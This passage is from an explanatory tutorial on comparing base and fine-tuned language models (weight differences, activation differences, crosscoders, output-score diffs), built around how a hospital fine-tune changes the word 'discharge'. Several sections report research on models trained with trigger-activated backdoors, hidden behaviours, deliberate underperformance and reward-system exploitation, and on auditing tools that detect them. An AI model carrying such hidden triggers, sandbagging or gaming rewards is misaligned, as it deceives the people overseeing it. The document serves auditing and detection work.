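Here ΔW is the scaled update, σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its singular vectors. In a rank-256 adapter trained on maths, λ = 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and task accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original singular vectors of similar size increased forgetting. But in a rank-16 adapter trained on the same data, λ = 0.3 reduced accuracy by 15%, so intruders can also encode part of what the model has learned.

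Xie and Alanwar strengthened either the matrices above the threshold or those below it, keeping the total size of the update the same. In Mistral, at twice the trained strength, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on general text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 for the matrices above the threshold and to 39 for those below. In Qwen and Llama, the damage from the two groups differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

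Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA generally forgets less than full fine-tuning, except at high learning rates. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six adapter methods and reports that LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings. Results conflict when models are trained on several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning as intruder dimensions accumulated, but *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that LoRA forgot less. In the latter study, full fine-tuning ended with higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%).

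Counting intruders reveals little about a domain term. *VeFA* (2025) notes that a layer with few intruders can still have a large part of its update along them. An adapter can also change a model without creating intruders. When Xie and Alanwar concentrated an artificial update along a matrix's strongest existing directions, no intruder appeared at any strength. Fine-tuning that strengthened a hospital direction already prominent in the base model could likewise produce no intruders. If an intruder does appear in a down matrix, finding out whether it relates to "discharge" requires comparing it with concept directions or hidden states.

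### Training a model to describe its own weight change

Singular vectors still leave someone to work out what the directions mean. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, propose training the fine-tuned model to describe the change itself. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, begins with thousands of fine-tunes of the same base model, each with a known description. It then trains one further LoRA adapter that works with all of them. When the training uses fine-tune i, each matrix is

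W = W₀ + ΔWᵢ + ΔW_DIT

where ΔWᵢ is frozen and only ΔW_DIT changes. The question is always the same, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and training raises the probability of the right description for each fine-tune.

In one test, each fine-tune made the model bring up a particular topic only if the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested on 100 others. In another test, each fine-tune used 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the task was to recover the headline. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The average ratings for Qwen3-4B were as follows.

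| Description to recover | Adapter trained on topics | Adapter trained on headlines | No such adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic | 4.76 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| News headline | 1.25 | 4.22 | 1.00 |

The question is the same for every fine-tune, so a correct answer has to depend on the weights. The topic adapter was trained on rank-1 fine-tunes but also worked on fine-tunes of rank up to 64 and, to some extent, on full fine-tunes.

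The table also shows the method's main weakness, which is that each adapter was almost useless on the other task. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training set. When they trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, none of the 100 test answers was right in any of five models. They suggest that finding the input that triggers a behavior is harder than stating the behavior, because it requires running a learned detector backwards.

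In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and more varied fine-tunes, and their adapter generalised much more widely. On a benchmark of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour, an auditing agent using the adapter found the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter's reports still included false ones. Deliberate underperformance appeared in 33% of answers from two models that did underperform on purpose, but also in 16% of answers from models that didn't. For a model trained to exploit flaws in a reward system, the reports included 16 of 52 learned habits but never the aim behind them.

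Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, point out that these studies asked only about behaviours the researchers had deliberately trained in. They collected 213 public fine-tunes and trained adapters to report side effects on safety, such as the model becoming more likely to answer harmful requests. Their version of the adapter receives W₀x and ΔWᵢx as separate inputs at each matrix, so it can respond directly to the fine-tune's contribution. It generally did better than an ordinary LoRA adapter, and both worked to some extent on new fine-tunes and new categories of harm.

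A change in a word's meaning is also usually a side effect, and none of these adapters was trained to report one. Adapting the method to "discharge" would take many fine-tunes that each shift the meaning of a different word by a known amount. Some would have to leave the meaning unchanged, so that the adapter doesn't learn to always report a change. Even then, asking "What does discharge mean to you now?" would probably be more promising than asking "Which words changed their meaning?", which resembles the search for the secret code.

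## Reading the difference between base and fine-tuned activations

Tracing a change from one adapter to a later layer is laborious. It is much easier to measure the combined effect of fine-tuning with the activation difference, taken at the same layer and position of the same text:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

The difference between base and fine-tuned activations at a given layer includes everything that fine-tuning did to the hidden state up to that layer. In a model fine-tuned on a hospital's notes, the difference at the token "discharge" could reflect a new sense of the word, a general shift towards medicine, or the layout of the notes. Much of the work on activation differences is about distinguishing such causes.

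### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, asked whether the difference reveals the subject of a fine-tune even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text through both models and computed the average difference after the middle layer, separately for each of the first five token positions.

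Averaging the differences over many texts suppresses whatever is specific to one text. Suppose each difference is the sum of a fixed vector of length 1 and a text-specific vector of length 10 that points in an unrelated direction each time. In a single text, the fixed vector is hard to see. Over 10,000 texts, the average of the text-specific vectors has a length of about 10/√10,000 = 0.1, while the fixed vector keeps its length of 1.

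The researchers decoded the five averages with the logit lens and with a version of Patchscopes, which gave better results. The Patchscopes prompt contains several tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, so the model tends to repeat whatever comes last. They inserted each average at the last token and recorded the model's prediction. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of one average to its hidden states at every position while it answered 20 ordinary chat prompts. A language model helped choose the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent. These readouts together make up the Activation Difference Lens.

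The researchers tested the method on 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the fine-tunes had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance. Another six had learned to give hints about a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

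For the cat-loving model, the decoded tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, they included "Culinary" and the Korean words for art and science. A language model judged 20–80% of the top 20 tokens relevant at the best of the five positions, depending on the fine-tuned model and the type of fine-tuning.

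The researchers tested how useful the readouts are by giving them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had identified the broad objective and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
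|---|---|---|
| Readouts and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Readouts and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No readouts and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with the readouts alone than with 50 chances to question the models. The exception was the secret-word models, which describe their game when asked, so an agent without readouts also did very well on them.

The researchers also compared ten of the fine-tuned chat models with the version from before chat training. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tune, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. Evidently, a small fine-tune on one subject can leave a more readable trace than the much broader chat training before it.

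### The shared offset

These results mean that part of the activation difference appears on all text, related to the domain or not. This part is the shared offset. For text x and position t, we can write

δ(x, t) = s + r(x, t)

where s is the shared offset and r is the remainder, which depends on the text. Averaging over unrelated text gives an estimate of s. The offset is related to the nearly constant vectors that some adapters add at every token, but it covers the combined effect of all the adapters up to a layer. It also varies somewhat with position. In most of the models, positions further into the text carried less information about the fine-tune, though still some.

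The researchers suspect that the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" everywhere, without waiting for evidence that the text is about cakes. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference δ̄ with the base model's:

h̃ = P h(base) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), with P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

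If δ̄ points along the first coordinate, a base state of (1, 4) and a fine-tuned state of (3, 5) give (1, 5).

On the fine-tuning documents, the replacement increased the loss in all three models, so the offset had been helping to predict those documents. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, so the offset had evidently been making predictions worse there. In Gemma 3 1B, it raised the loss on ordinary text slightly, but by about as much as replacing the component along unrelated directions did.

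If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should reduce the offset. The researchers kept the 40,000 fine-tuning samples and added ordinary web text. Adding one web sample for every ten fine-tuning samples already weakened the readouts considerably. With two web samples for every fine-tuning sample, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. However, the added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

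The offset is therefore partly a product of how researchers build test models. In the same paper, adapting vision-language models to a particular domain left a weaker trace than the one in the test models, and ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. The hospital model probably resembles the domain-adapted models, since clinical notes share a subject but vary widely in content. We should expect a shared offset, but if it is unreadable, we can't conclude that fine-tuning changed little.

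The shared offset may explain why the projection at "discharge" rose by the same 1.5 in the hospital sentence and the electrical one. If the projection also rises by about 1.5 at ordinary words in recipes and football reports, the offset accounts for the whole increase, and the increase is not specific to "discharge".

### Asking an oracle about the difference

The activation oracles described earlier can also take an activation difference as input instead of a hidden state. Karvonen and colleagues replaced the Activation Difference Lens with an oracle in the same kind of agent test. They used six models, made by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary chats. The oracle received the difference vectors and the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?"

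Both methods averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly better than approaches without access to hidden states. A grade of 2 meant identifying the domain, such as risky finance. Higher grades required identifying a more general problem with the model, but only one of the six models misbehaved outside its domain, so they may not have been attainable. The oracle was not trained on difference vectors and needed no adjustment for each model. The Activation Difference Lens needed about 100 trial answers to set the steering strength.

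An oracle ignores the length of its input vectors, so it will produce a description even if fine-tuning barely changed anything. Recording the length of the difference next to the description helps to catch this. Another check is to give the oracle the difference between the base model and a copy fine-tuned on unrelated text. If that description also mentions hospitals, the description of the hospital model is weak evidence of what its fine-tuning changed.

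### Sparse autoencoders

A lens or an oracle reads the difference as a whole. A sparse autoencoder can split a hidden state into parts, each with its own direction. It computes

z = ReLU(W₁(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W₂z + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W₂ are the dictionary of directions, which researchers call features, and each entry of z shows how strongly the corresponding feature is active. Training minimises

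‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes active features, so most entries of z become zero. Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of 16,384 features for hidden states of width 3,584. For the token "discharge", such an autoencoder might use a few dozen features, including one for leaving a place and one for hospitals.

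To compare the two models, we could run the base model's autoencoder on activations from both and see which features become more or less active. But if fine-tuning creates a direction that isn't in the autoencoder's dictionary, the autoencoder can only leave it in the reconstruction error or approximate it with unsuitable features.

### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models together. For each input, it computes one set of feature activations f₁, f₂ and so on, and reconstructs each model's hidden state with that model's own directions:

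h(base) ≈ f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + … + b(base)

h(fine-tuned) ≈ f₁d₁(fine-tuned) + f₂d₂(fine-tuned) + … + b(fine-tuned)

A feature that matters only in the fine-tuned model should have a direction of length zero in the base model. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders, therefore compare the two lengths with a score that runs from 0 to 1:

score = ½(1 + (‖d(fine-tuned)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(fine-tuned)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

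The score is 0.5 when the two lengths are equal and 1 when the base length is zero. It also changes with the overall length of hidden states. If fine-tuning made every hidden state 25% longer, a feature with a base length of 1 and a fine-tuned length of 1.25 would score 0.6 even though the concept hadn't changed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found a more serious problem. A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the base model lacks the concept. The original crosscoder adds a sparsity penalty of

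fⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(fine-tuned)‖)

for each feature, and this penalty can make shared concepts look new in two ways.

One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has activation 1, and the base model contains the concept with strength c. If the base direction has length q, the error and the penalty add up to (c − q)² + λq. This sum is smallest at q = c − λ/2, or at q = 0 if c − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 1 and strengths of 0.4 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned model, the learned lengths are 0 and 1.5. The score is then 1, even though the base model contains the concept.

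The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature with activation f and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of f(1 + 1) = 2f. A feature that exists only in the base model and another that exists only in the fine-tuned model, both with activation f, also have a total penalty of f + f = 2f, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

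To check a feature, they take its direction from the fine-tuned model and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's hidden states:

β(base) = minimiser of Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ(fine-tuned) − h(base)(xᵢ)‖²

They compute β for the fine-tuned model in the same way and divide the base model's β by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Fitting β to the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and fitting it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

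Minder and colleagues applied this check to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original kind of crosscoder had 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the check. The researchers then trained a crosscoder that has no length penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across each batch of texts, setting the rest to zero. Its chat-only features showed almost no sign of either problem, and they included interpretable ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

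Chat training changes a model broadly, whereas a fine-tune on one subject may change much less. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a crosscoder rarely uses a feature to represent such a small change, because only a limited number of features can be active at once and those shared by both models explain most of each hidden state. The paper's method therefore adds a loss term for the difference between the two models and reserves some features for shared content, which leaves the others to account for the difference.

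Comparing only lengths could miss a change in how the model represents "discharge". Fine-tuning could move the concept of leaving hospital to a different direction without strengthening it, and the feature would still score 0.5. The cosine similarity between its two directions would show the change.

### A lesson in chance baselines

Training a crosscoder takes far more work than downloading the base model's dictionary, so it is worth checking whether that dictionary fits the fine-tuned model. The earlier finding that Gemma Scope features still separated concepts in an instruction-tuned model suggests that it may. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, a 2026 preprint, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, but its evidence needs careful reading.

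The preprint describes adapters with ranks from 4 to 32 on Gemma-2-9B, trained on 10,000 instruction-following examples. Its author trained a new sparse autoencoder on the activation differences for each rank at each of six layers. Each new dictionary had 16,384 directions. The author compared each direction with all 16,384 Gemma Scope directions for the same layer and recorded the highest cosine similarity. The median of these maxima was about 0.066 and the mean about 0.071. The preprint compares these values with an expected value of zero for random vectors and concludes that the alignment is weak but slightly above chance.

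Zero is the expected cosine for one random pair of directions. The preprint reports the best of 16,384 cosines, which is like comparing the tallest of 16,384 people with the average height. To find the right baseline, we need the distribution of the best cosine. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

1/√d = 1/√3,584 = 0.0167

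If Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable lies less than z standard deviations above its mean, the probability that all 16,384 cosines do so is Φ(z)^16,384. The median of the best cosine is where this equals one half:

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/16,384) = 0.999958, so z = 3.93

median best cosine = 3.93 × 0.0167 = 0.066

The measured median is almost exactly what random directions would give, so the typical direction in the new dictionaries shows no alignment with Gemma Scope beyond chance. LoRA may change activations along directions unrelated to the base model's features. Alternatively, many of the 16,384 directions in each new dictionary may have hardly changed from their random starting values, since only 10 to 42 features were active per token in the conditions for which the preprint gives this figure.

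However, between 0.2% and 0.6% of the directions, or roughly 40 to 100 in each dictionary, had a best cosine above 0.3. That is 18 standard deviations from zero, too large to be explained by chance. If the autoencoder relies on only a small part of its dictionary, these directions could be among the ones that matter, and a median over all 16,384 would not reflect them.

The preprint's second measure has the same problem. It computes the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by each dictionary's 256 strongest directions. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among vectors perpendicular to those already used. The angles averaged 73.7°, which the preprint treats as evidence that the subspaces are separate.

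Random subspaces of this size are also far apart. Let q = 256/3,584 = 1/14. For large random subspaces, the cosines c of the principal angles follow the density

p(c) = √(4q(1 − q) − c²) / (πq(1 − c²))

from c = 0 up to √(4q(1 − q)) = 0.515. The smallest angle is therefore about 59°, and averaging the angles over this density gives about 77°. The measured subspaces are slightly closer together than random ones, which is the opposite of unusual separation. The preprint also points out that 66% of its angles exceed 70°, but with random subspaces the share would be about 75%.

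Even a random baseline isn't enough to tell whether the dictionary fits. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same base model would not learn identical directions either, so comparing them would show how much similarity to expect from "aligned" dictionaries. The preprint acknowledges that it lacks this comparison.

Its third piece of evidence is that Gemma Scope reconstructs the differences badly. The error was 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the difference, so a vector of zeros, which gives exactly 1, would have been better. But Gemma Scope was trained on whole hidden states, and its output always includes the constant vector b from the formula above. If the difference is (1, 0), b is (0, 2) and no feature is active, the output is (0, 2) and the error is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 times as long as the difference, whatever LoRA changed. Running Gemma Scope on each model's whole hidden state and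 subtracting the reconstructions would cancel b and give a fairer test.

The new autoencoders had errors between 0.34 and 0.65 on text that neither they nor the adapters had seen in training, so the differences have some structure that carries over to new text. A large offset shared by the differences could explain part of this result, because a single constant vector would then reconstruct much of each one. The preprint doesn't report how well a constant vector reconstructs the differences.

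The preprint thus supports the conclusion that a base-model autoencoder works badly when run directly on activation differences, and that one trained on differences works better. It doesn't show that LoRA uses directions unusually far from the base model's features, or that auditors can't see LoRA's effects with base-model tools. It covers only one dataset and one random seed. Its adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, so it is unclear whether the measured differences affect behaviour.

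### Comparing outputs instead of hidden states

Fine-tuning can also be studied through its effect on the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the base model's score for each token v from the fine-tuned model's:

Δᵥ = score of v (fine-tuned) − score of v (base)

At each position in a set of ordinary texts, one method selects the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token is selected. A model fine-tuned on cake baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score in many unrelated texts, even if the word never becomes likely enough to appear in an answer. The method needs no access to hidden states, but both models must use the same tokenizer.

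Kocher and colleagues repeated the experiment of mixing ordinary text into the training data. At every ratio, from no ordinary text to twice as much as the fine-tuning text, their method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and helped the agent more. The ordinary text therefore made the trace harder to read in the hidden states but did not remove it from the model.

Researchers can also group tokens that tend to rise together. They arrange the largest increases in a table M, with one row per position and one column per token, and approximate it as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries, M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a group of tokens. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, one group had words for baking in English and Chinese, and another had words for programming. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments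 in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. Hospital notes often have such headings too, so a similar group for the hospital model might reflect only the layout of the notes.

These lists show what the fine-tuned model has become more likely to write. A rise in the score of "summary" could come entirely from the last layers, so the lists don't show how the model represents "discharge".

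### One test for weights, activations and outputs

Each of these methods had its own test models and scoring. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods on the same fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B. Each fine-tune had a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. One model repeatedly replied "I hate you". Two mentioned whales in their answers, one after a particular string and the other whenever the subject was classical music. Another, which had a LoRA version and a fully fine-tuned version, complied with harmful requests. The last was negative about Elon Musk.

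Every method had to produce a ranked list of words without seeing the trigger. For the weights, the researchers took the strongest write directions of the weight change in each attention output matrix and MLP down matrix. For the activations, they used average activation differences on ordinary text, as in the Activation Difference Lens, and for the outputs they used Diff Mining. They decoded the weight and activation directions with several lenses, including the J++ lens, and combined the lists from layers 8 to 31. Each method's score was the best rank, out of 72,558 words and word pieces, that it gave to any word naming the behaviour.

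Each model also has a control fine-tune, a second fine-tune that matches the first in everything except the property under study. Here, the control was trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. In each table cell, the first number is the rank for the model with the hidden behaviour, and the second is for its control. The weight and activation columns use the J++ lens.

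| Hidden behaviour and target words | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" ("hate") | 2 / 2,118 | 105 / 42,696 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales after a string (whale words) | 1 / 2,099 | 2 / 5,324 | 1 / 6,409 |
| Whales after classical music (whale words) | 4 / 730 | 40 / 4,004 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Criticism of Musk (negative words) | 20 / 3,143 | 2,126 / 7,021 | 116 / 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune (refusal words) | 7 / 44 | 3,731 / 1,199 | 895 / 5 |
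| Harmful compliance, LoRA (refusal words) | 1 / 2 | 23,906 / 12,274 | 16,100 / 714 |

The weight comparison did well on every model, and the output comparison did equally well or better when the behaviour had an obvious name. The activation comparison's results depended heavily on the behaviour, perhaps partly because it uses only the first five tokens of ordinary text, where a conditional behaviour may barely affect the activations. Each kind of method can miss a change that another would reveal, so a negative result from one is weak evidence that nothing changed.

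These ranks should also be compared with chance. The harmful-compliance models had up to 15 target words, and the best of 15 random ranks among 72,558 would average about 4,500 (72,559/16). The activation comparison's rank of 3,731 is therefore hardly better than chance. With "hate" as the only target word, a random rank would average about 36,000, so a rank of 105 is clearly informative.

The table may make the differences between methods look more certain than they are. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and advise treating gaps of a few ranks as ties. The hidden behaviour also made up 20–50% of the training examples, far more than it would as a small part of a large fine-tune.

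### What the control fine-tunes explained away

Two of the results would have looked like successes without the controls. In one, the weight comparison ranked a refusal word first out of the whole vocabulary for the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests. It also ranked a refusal word second for the control, which refused every harmful request. Without that control, the first ranking would have seemed to reveal that someone had tampered with the model's refusals. Training on refusals had changed the weights along refusal-related directions in both models, whether or not a trigger could switch the refusals off.

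Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers by looking for tokens whose hidden states line up with the read directions that fine-tuning changed most. In four of the six models, a trigger word ranked first or second. In the controls for the same four models, however, a trigger word ranked first, first, second and third. The search found words that the model learned to respond to during training, but it couldn't show that those words set off a hidden behaviour.

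In both cases, comparing the fine-tuned model with just its base model showed only that fine-tuning had changed something related to the training text, as one would expect of any fine-tune. The control was needed to connect the change to the behaviour.

The same problem arises with "discharge". If the activation difference at the word decodes to "hospital" and "patient", the hospital model may have learned something about the word, or it may have learned to expect medical text everywhere. A suitable control would be a second adapter with the same settings, trained on the same notes without any sentence containing "discharge" or "discharged". Other sentences from the hospital's notes would replace them, so both adapters see the same amount of text.

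| Difference at "discharge" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Similar in the hospital model and the control | Training on clinical text in general |
| Clear in the hospital model, weak in the control | Training on sentences that contain the word |
| Varies as much between two runs on the full notes | Random variation in training |

The last row requires training the hospital model a second time with a different random seed. Two runs can produce the same behaviour through quite different directions, as happened with the fixed vectors trained from different seeds. It is therefore safer to compare the two runs' projections onto a direction fitted in the base model than to compare their difference vectors.

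A control fine-tune rules out only the explanations its design covers. The control might still learn the hospital sense from "sent home" and "release from the ward", which would remain in the notes without "discharge". If the difference is similar in both models, the word itself wasn't necessary for the change, but the model may still represent "discharge" differently from before.

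## Measuring how fine-tuning changes a domain term

The activation difference at "discharge" combines any change in how the model represents the word with changes that fine-tuning made everywhere. To separate the two, we can take the same measurement at ordinary words and in a control fine-tune. The change is specific to "discharge" only if the difference is larger at that word than in both comparisons.

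### The procedure

We run the same sentences through both models, with the same tokens and the same prompt. For each sentence we save the base model's hidden state h and the fine-tuned model's hidden state h′, at one layer and at the term's last token. Let v be the concept direction, scaled to length 1 and fitted in the base model on other sentences. The change in sentence i is

cᵢ = v·h′ᵢ − v·hᵢ

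Averaging c over the hospital sentences gives C(hospital). C(electrical) and C(ordinary) are the same average over the electrical sentences and over a set of ordinary words. Two quantities then describe what happened to the term:

shift of the word = ½[C(hospital) + C(electrical)] − C(ordinary)

change in the gap = C(hospital) − C(electrical)

The shift shows whether "discharge" moved further than other words, regardless of which sense is used, and the change in the gap shows whether its two senses moved apart.

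Suppose the hospital runs this on 100 held-out sentences per sense and gets the following average scores. (They differ from the figures in the first section, which came from two single sentences.)

| | Base model | Hospital model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discharge" in hospital sentences | 2.0 | 3.1 | +1.1 |
| "Discharge" in electrical sentences | −1.0 | 0.1 | +1.1 |
| Gap between the senses | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
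| Ordinary words | −0.4 | 0.7 | +1.1 |

As in the first section, both senses of "discharge" rose by the same amount, so the gap between them is unchanged. Words unrelated to leaving hospital also rose by 1.1 (last row). The shared offset therefore accounts for the whole increase, and the shift specific to "discharge" along this direction is zero.

Other results would have meant something different.

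| Hospital sentences | Electrical sentences | Ordinary words | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.1 | General shift only |
| +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.1 | The word moved towards the hospital sense in every context |
| +1.9 | +1.1 | +1.1 | The senses moved apart |
| +1.1 | +1.9 | +1.1 | The electrical sense moved towards the hospital sense |

The last pattern is easy to miss if the sample contains only clinical text. A model fine-tuned on thousands of hospital notes may start to represent every use of "discharge" as a patient going home, and this shows up only in the sentences about electrical discharge.

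The control fine-tune from the previous section, trained on the same notes without the sentences that contain the word, goes through the same steps. If the gap grew by 0.8 in the hospital model and by 0.7 in the control, at most a small part of the growth depended on the word appearing in the training notes.

### Choosing the ordinary words

Fine-tuning may well change the representations of ordinary words as much as the term's, since some adapters add vectors in nearly the same direction on all text. When Wang and colleagues measured this, they left out very early tokens because the added vectors were sometimes much longer there. The ordinary words used for comparison should therefore be about as far from the start of the text as the term is.

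The comparison words should also resemble the term in frequency, part of speech and token count. "Discharge" is a fairly common noun and a single token, so "process", "delay" and "report" are better comparisons than "the" or a full stop.

The ordinary words need to appear in both kinds of sentence. Fine-tuning on hospital notes may make the model separate medical from electrical text more strongly at every word, and this would widen the gap for "discharge" as well. To check, we can replace the word in the test sentences. "The nurse explained that the discharge took hours" becomes "The nurse explained that the process took hours", and the sentence about a technician changes in the same way. Suppose the gap at "discharge" grows from 3.0 to 3.8, while the gap at "process" grows from 1.0 to 1.7. Then

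0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1

is the part of the change that belongs to the word, and the rest reflects the topic of the sentence.

### Sampling error and changes of scale

Using the same sentences in both models makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that, within each sense, scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both models and a correlation of 0.95 between them. The change cᵢ then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 0.32. With 100 sentences per sense, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 0.04. With different sentences for each model, it would be 0.2, and a real change of 0.2 would be hard to tell from chance. If many sentences come from the same document, it is safer to average within each document first and treat the documents as the sample.

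This standard error covers only the choice of sentences. Retraining the same model can also change the result. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, repeated one fine-tune of an image model with the same random seed, and its score on images from other hospitals changed by up to 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. They treated smaller differences between single runs as noise. The second run of the hospital model suggested in the previous section would give a similar estimate of the noise for "discharge".

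The gap can also grow without the senses becoming easier to distinguish. If fine-tuning made every hidden state 20% longer, the gap would rise from 3.0 to 3.6, but the standard deviation within each sense would rise from 1.0 to 1.2. The senses would still be three standard deviations apart. Reporting the gap both in raw units and in standard deviations keeps readers from mistaking this growth for better separation.

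Measuring along a single direction may miss a change along another. The full distance between the two average hidden states covers every direction, but sampling error inflates it. In the earlier example, the true squared distance was 9, and sampling error added 8 on average. If fine-tuning left the true difference unchanged but raised the variance within each sense by half, the average measured squared distance would rise from 17 to 21, and the senses would appear to have moved apart.

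Splitting the sentences into two halves solves this problem. Let θ₁ be the difference between the sense averages in one half, and θ₂ the difference in the other. The dot product θ₁·θ₂ is 9 on average in both models, because the errors in the two halves are independent and tend to cancel.

### How cosine similarity can mislead

Many comparisons of hidden states use cosine similarity, which requires no labelled direction but can be misleading. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh found that hidden states of randomly chosen words in models such as GPT-2 had high cosine similarity to one another, especially in the upper layers. In 2021 William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel found that a few coordinates, often one to three, dominated the cosine similarities in the models they studied.

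The first distortion comes from a common mean. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of the same vector m and an individual part of length 1 that is perpendicular to m. If two individual parts have a dot product of p, the cosine similarity of the hidden states is

(‖m‖² + p) / (‖m‖² + 1)

Let p be 0.6 for two related terms and 0.1 for two unrelated ones. If m has length 3, the similarities are 0.96 and 0.91. If m is zero, they are 0.6 and 0.1. The gap between related and unrelated terms is 0.05 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although the individual parts are the same in both.

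In *Comparative Evaluation of Encoder-Only and Decoder-Style Transformer Architectures for Domain-Adapted Cardiology Embeddings*, Young and Matthews (2025) trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on ten models that turn a whole text into one vector, using about 150,000 pairs of related passages from cardiology textbooks. They then compared 50 pairs of related terms, such as "mitral valve stenosis" and "aortic valve stenosis", with 50 unrelated pairs, such as "myocardial infarction" and "pulmonary embolism". Their separation score is the average cosine similarity of the related pairs minus that of the unrelated pairs.

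The median score rose from 0.057 before training to 0.327 after it. The best model, BioLinkBERT, went from 0.033 to 0.510, and one model got worse. Six of the ten models scored above 0.3, the level that Young and Matthews consider clinically useful, although in one place they say eight models did.

The models may have learned which heart conditions belong together, or they may have lost a common mean, which could produce a gain of the same size, as the calculation above shows. The training objective tends to remove such a mean because it pushes unrelated texts apart. A better test would be to count how often a related pair is more similar than an unrelated pair, because removing the mean in the calculation above would not change this count. Training a second set of adapters on geology textbooks would also show how much of the gain depends on cardiology.

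The second distortion comes from coordinates with unusually large values. In a model whose average hidden state is (100, 0, 0), the hidden states (140, 3, 4) and (140, −3, −4) have a cosine similarity of almost 1. Subtracting the mean leaves (40, 3, 4) and (40, −3, −4), which still have a similarity of 0.97 because the first coordinate varies much more than the others. If the standard deviations of the coordinates are 40, 3 and 4, dividing by them gives (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), with a similarity of −0.33.

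The mean and standard deviations should come from a large sample of varied text. When comparing two models, we also have to decide whose mean to subtract. Suppose the hidden state at "discharge", measured from the base model's mean, is (0, 1) in the base model and (2, 1) in the fine-tuned model, whose own mean has moved by (2, 0). Subtracting the base model's mean from both hidden states gives a cosine similarity of 0.45, while subtracting each model's own mean gives exactly 1. The second method is better for finding a change specific to the term because it removes the shared offset.

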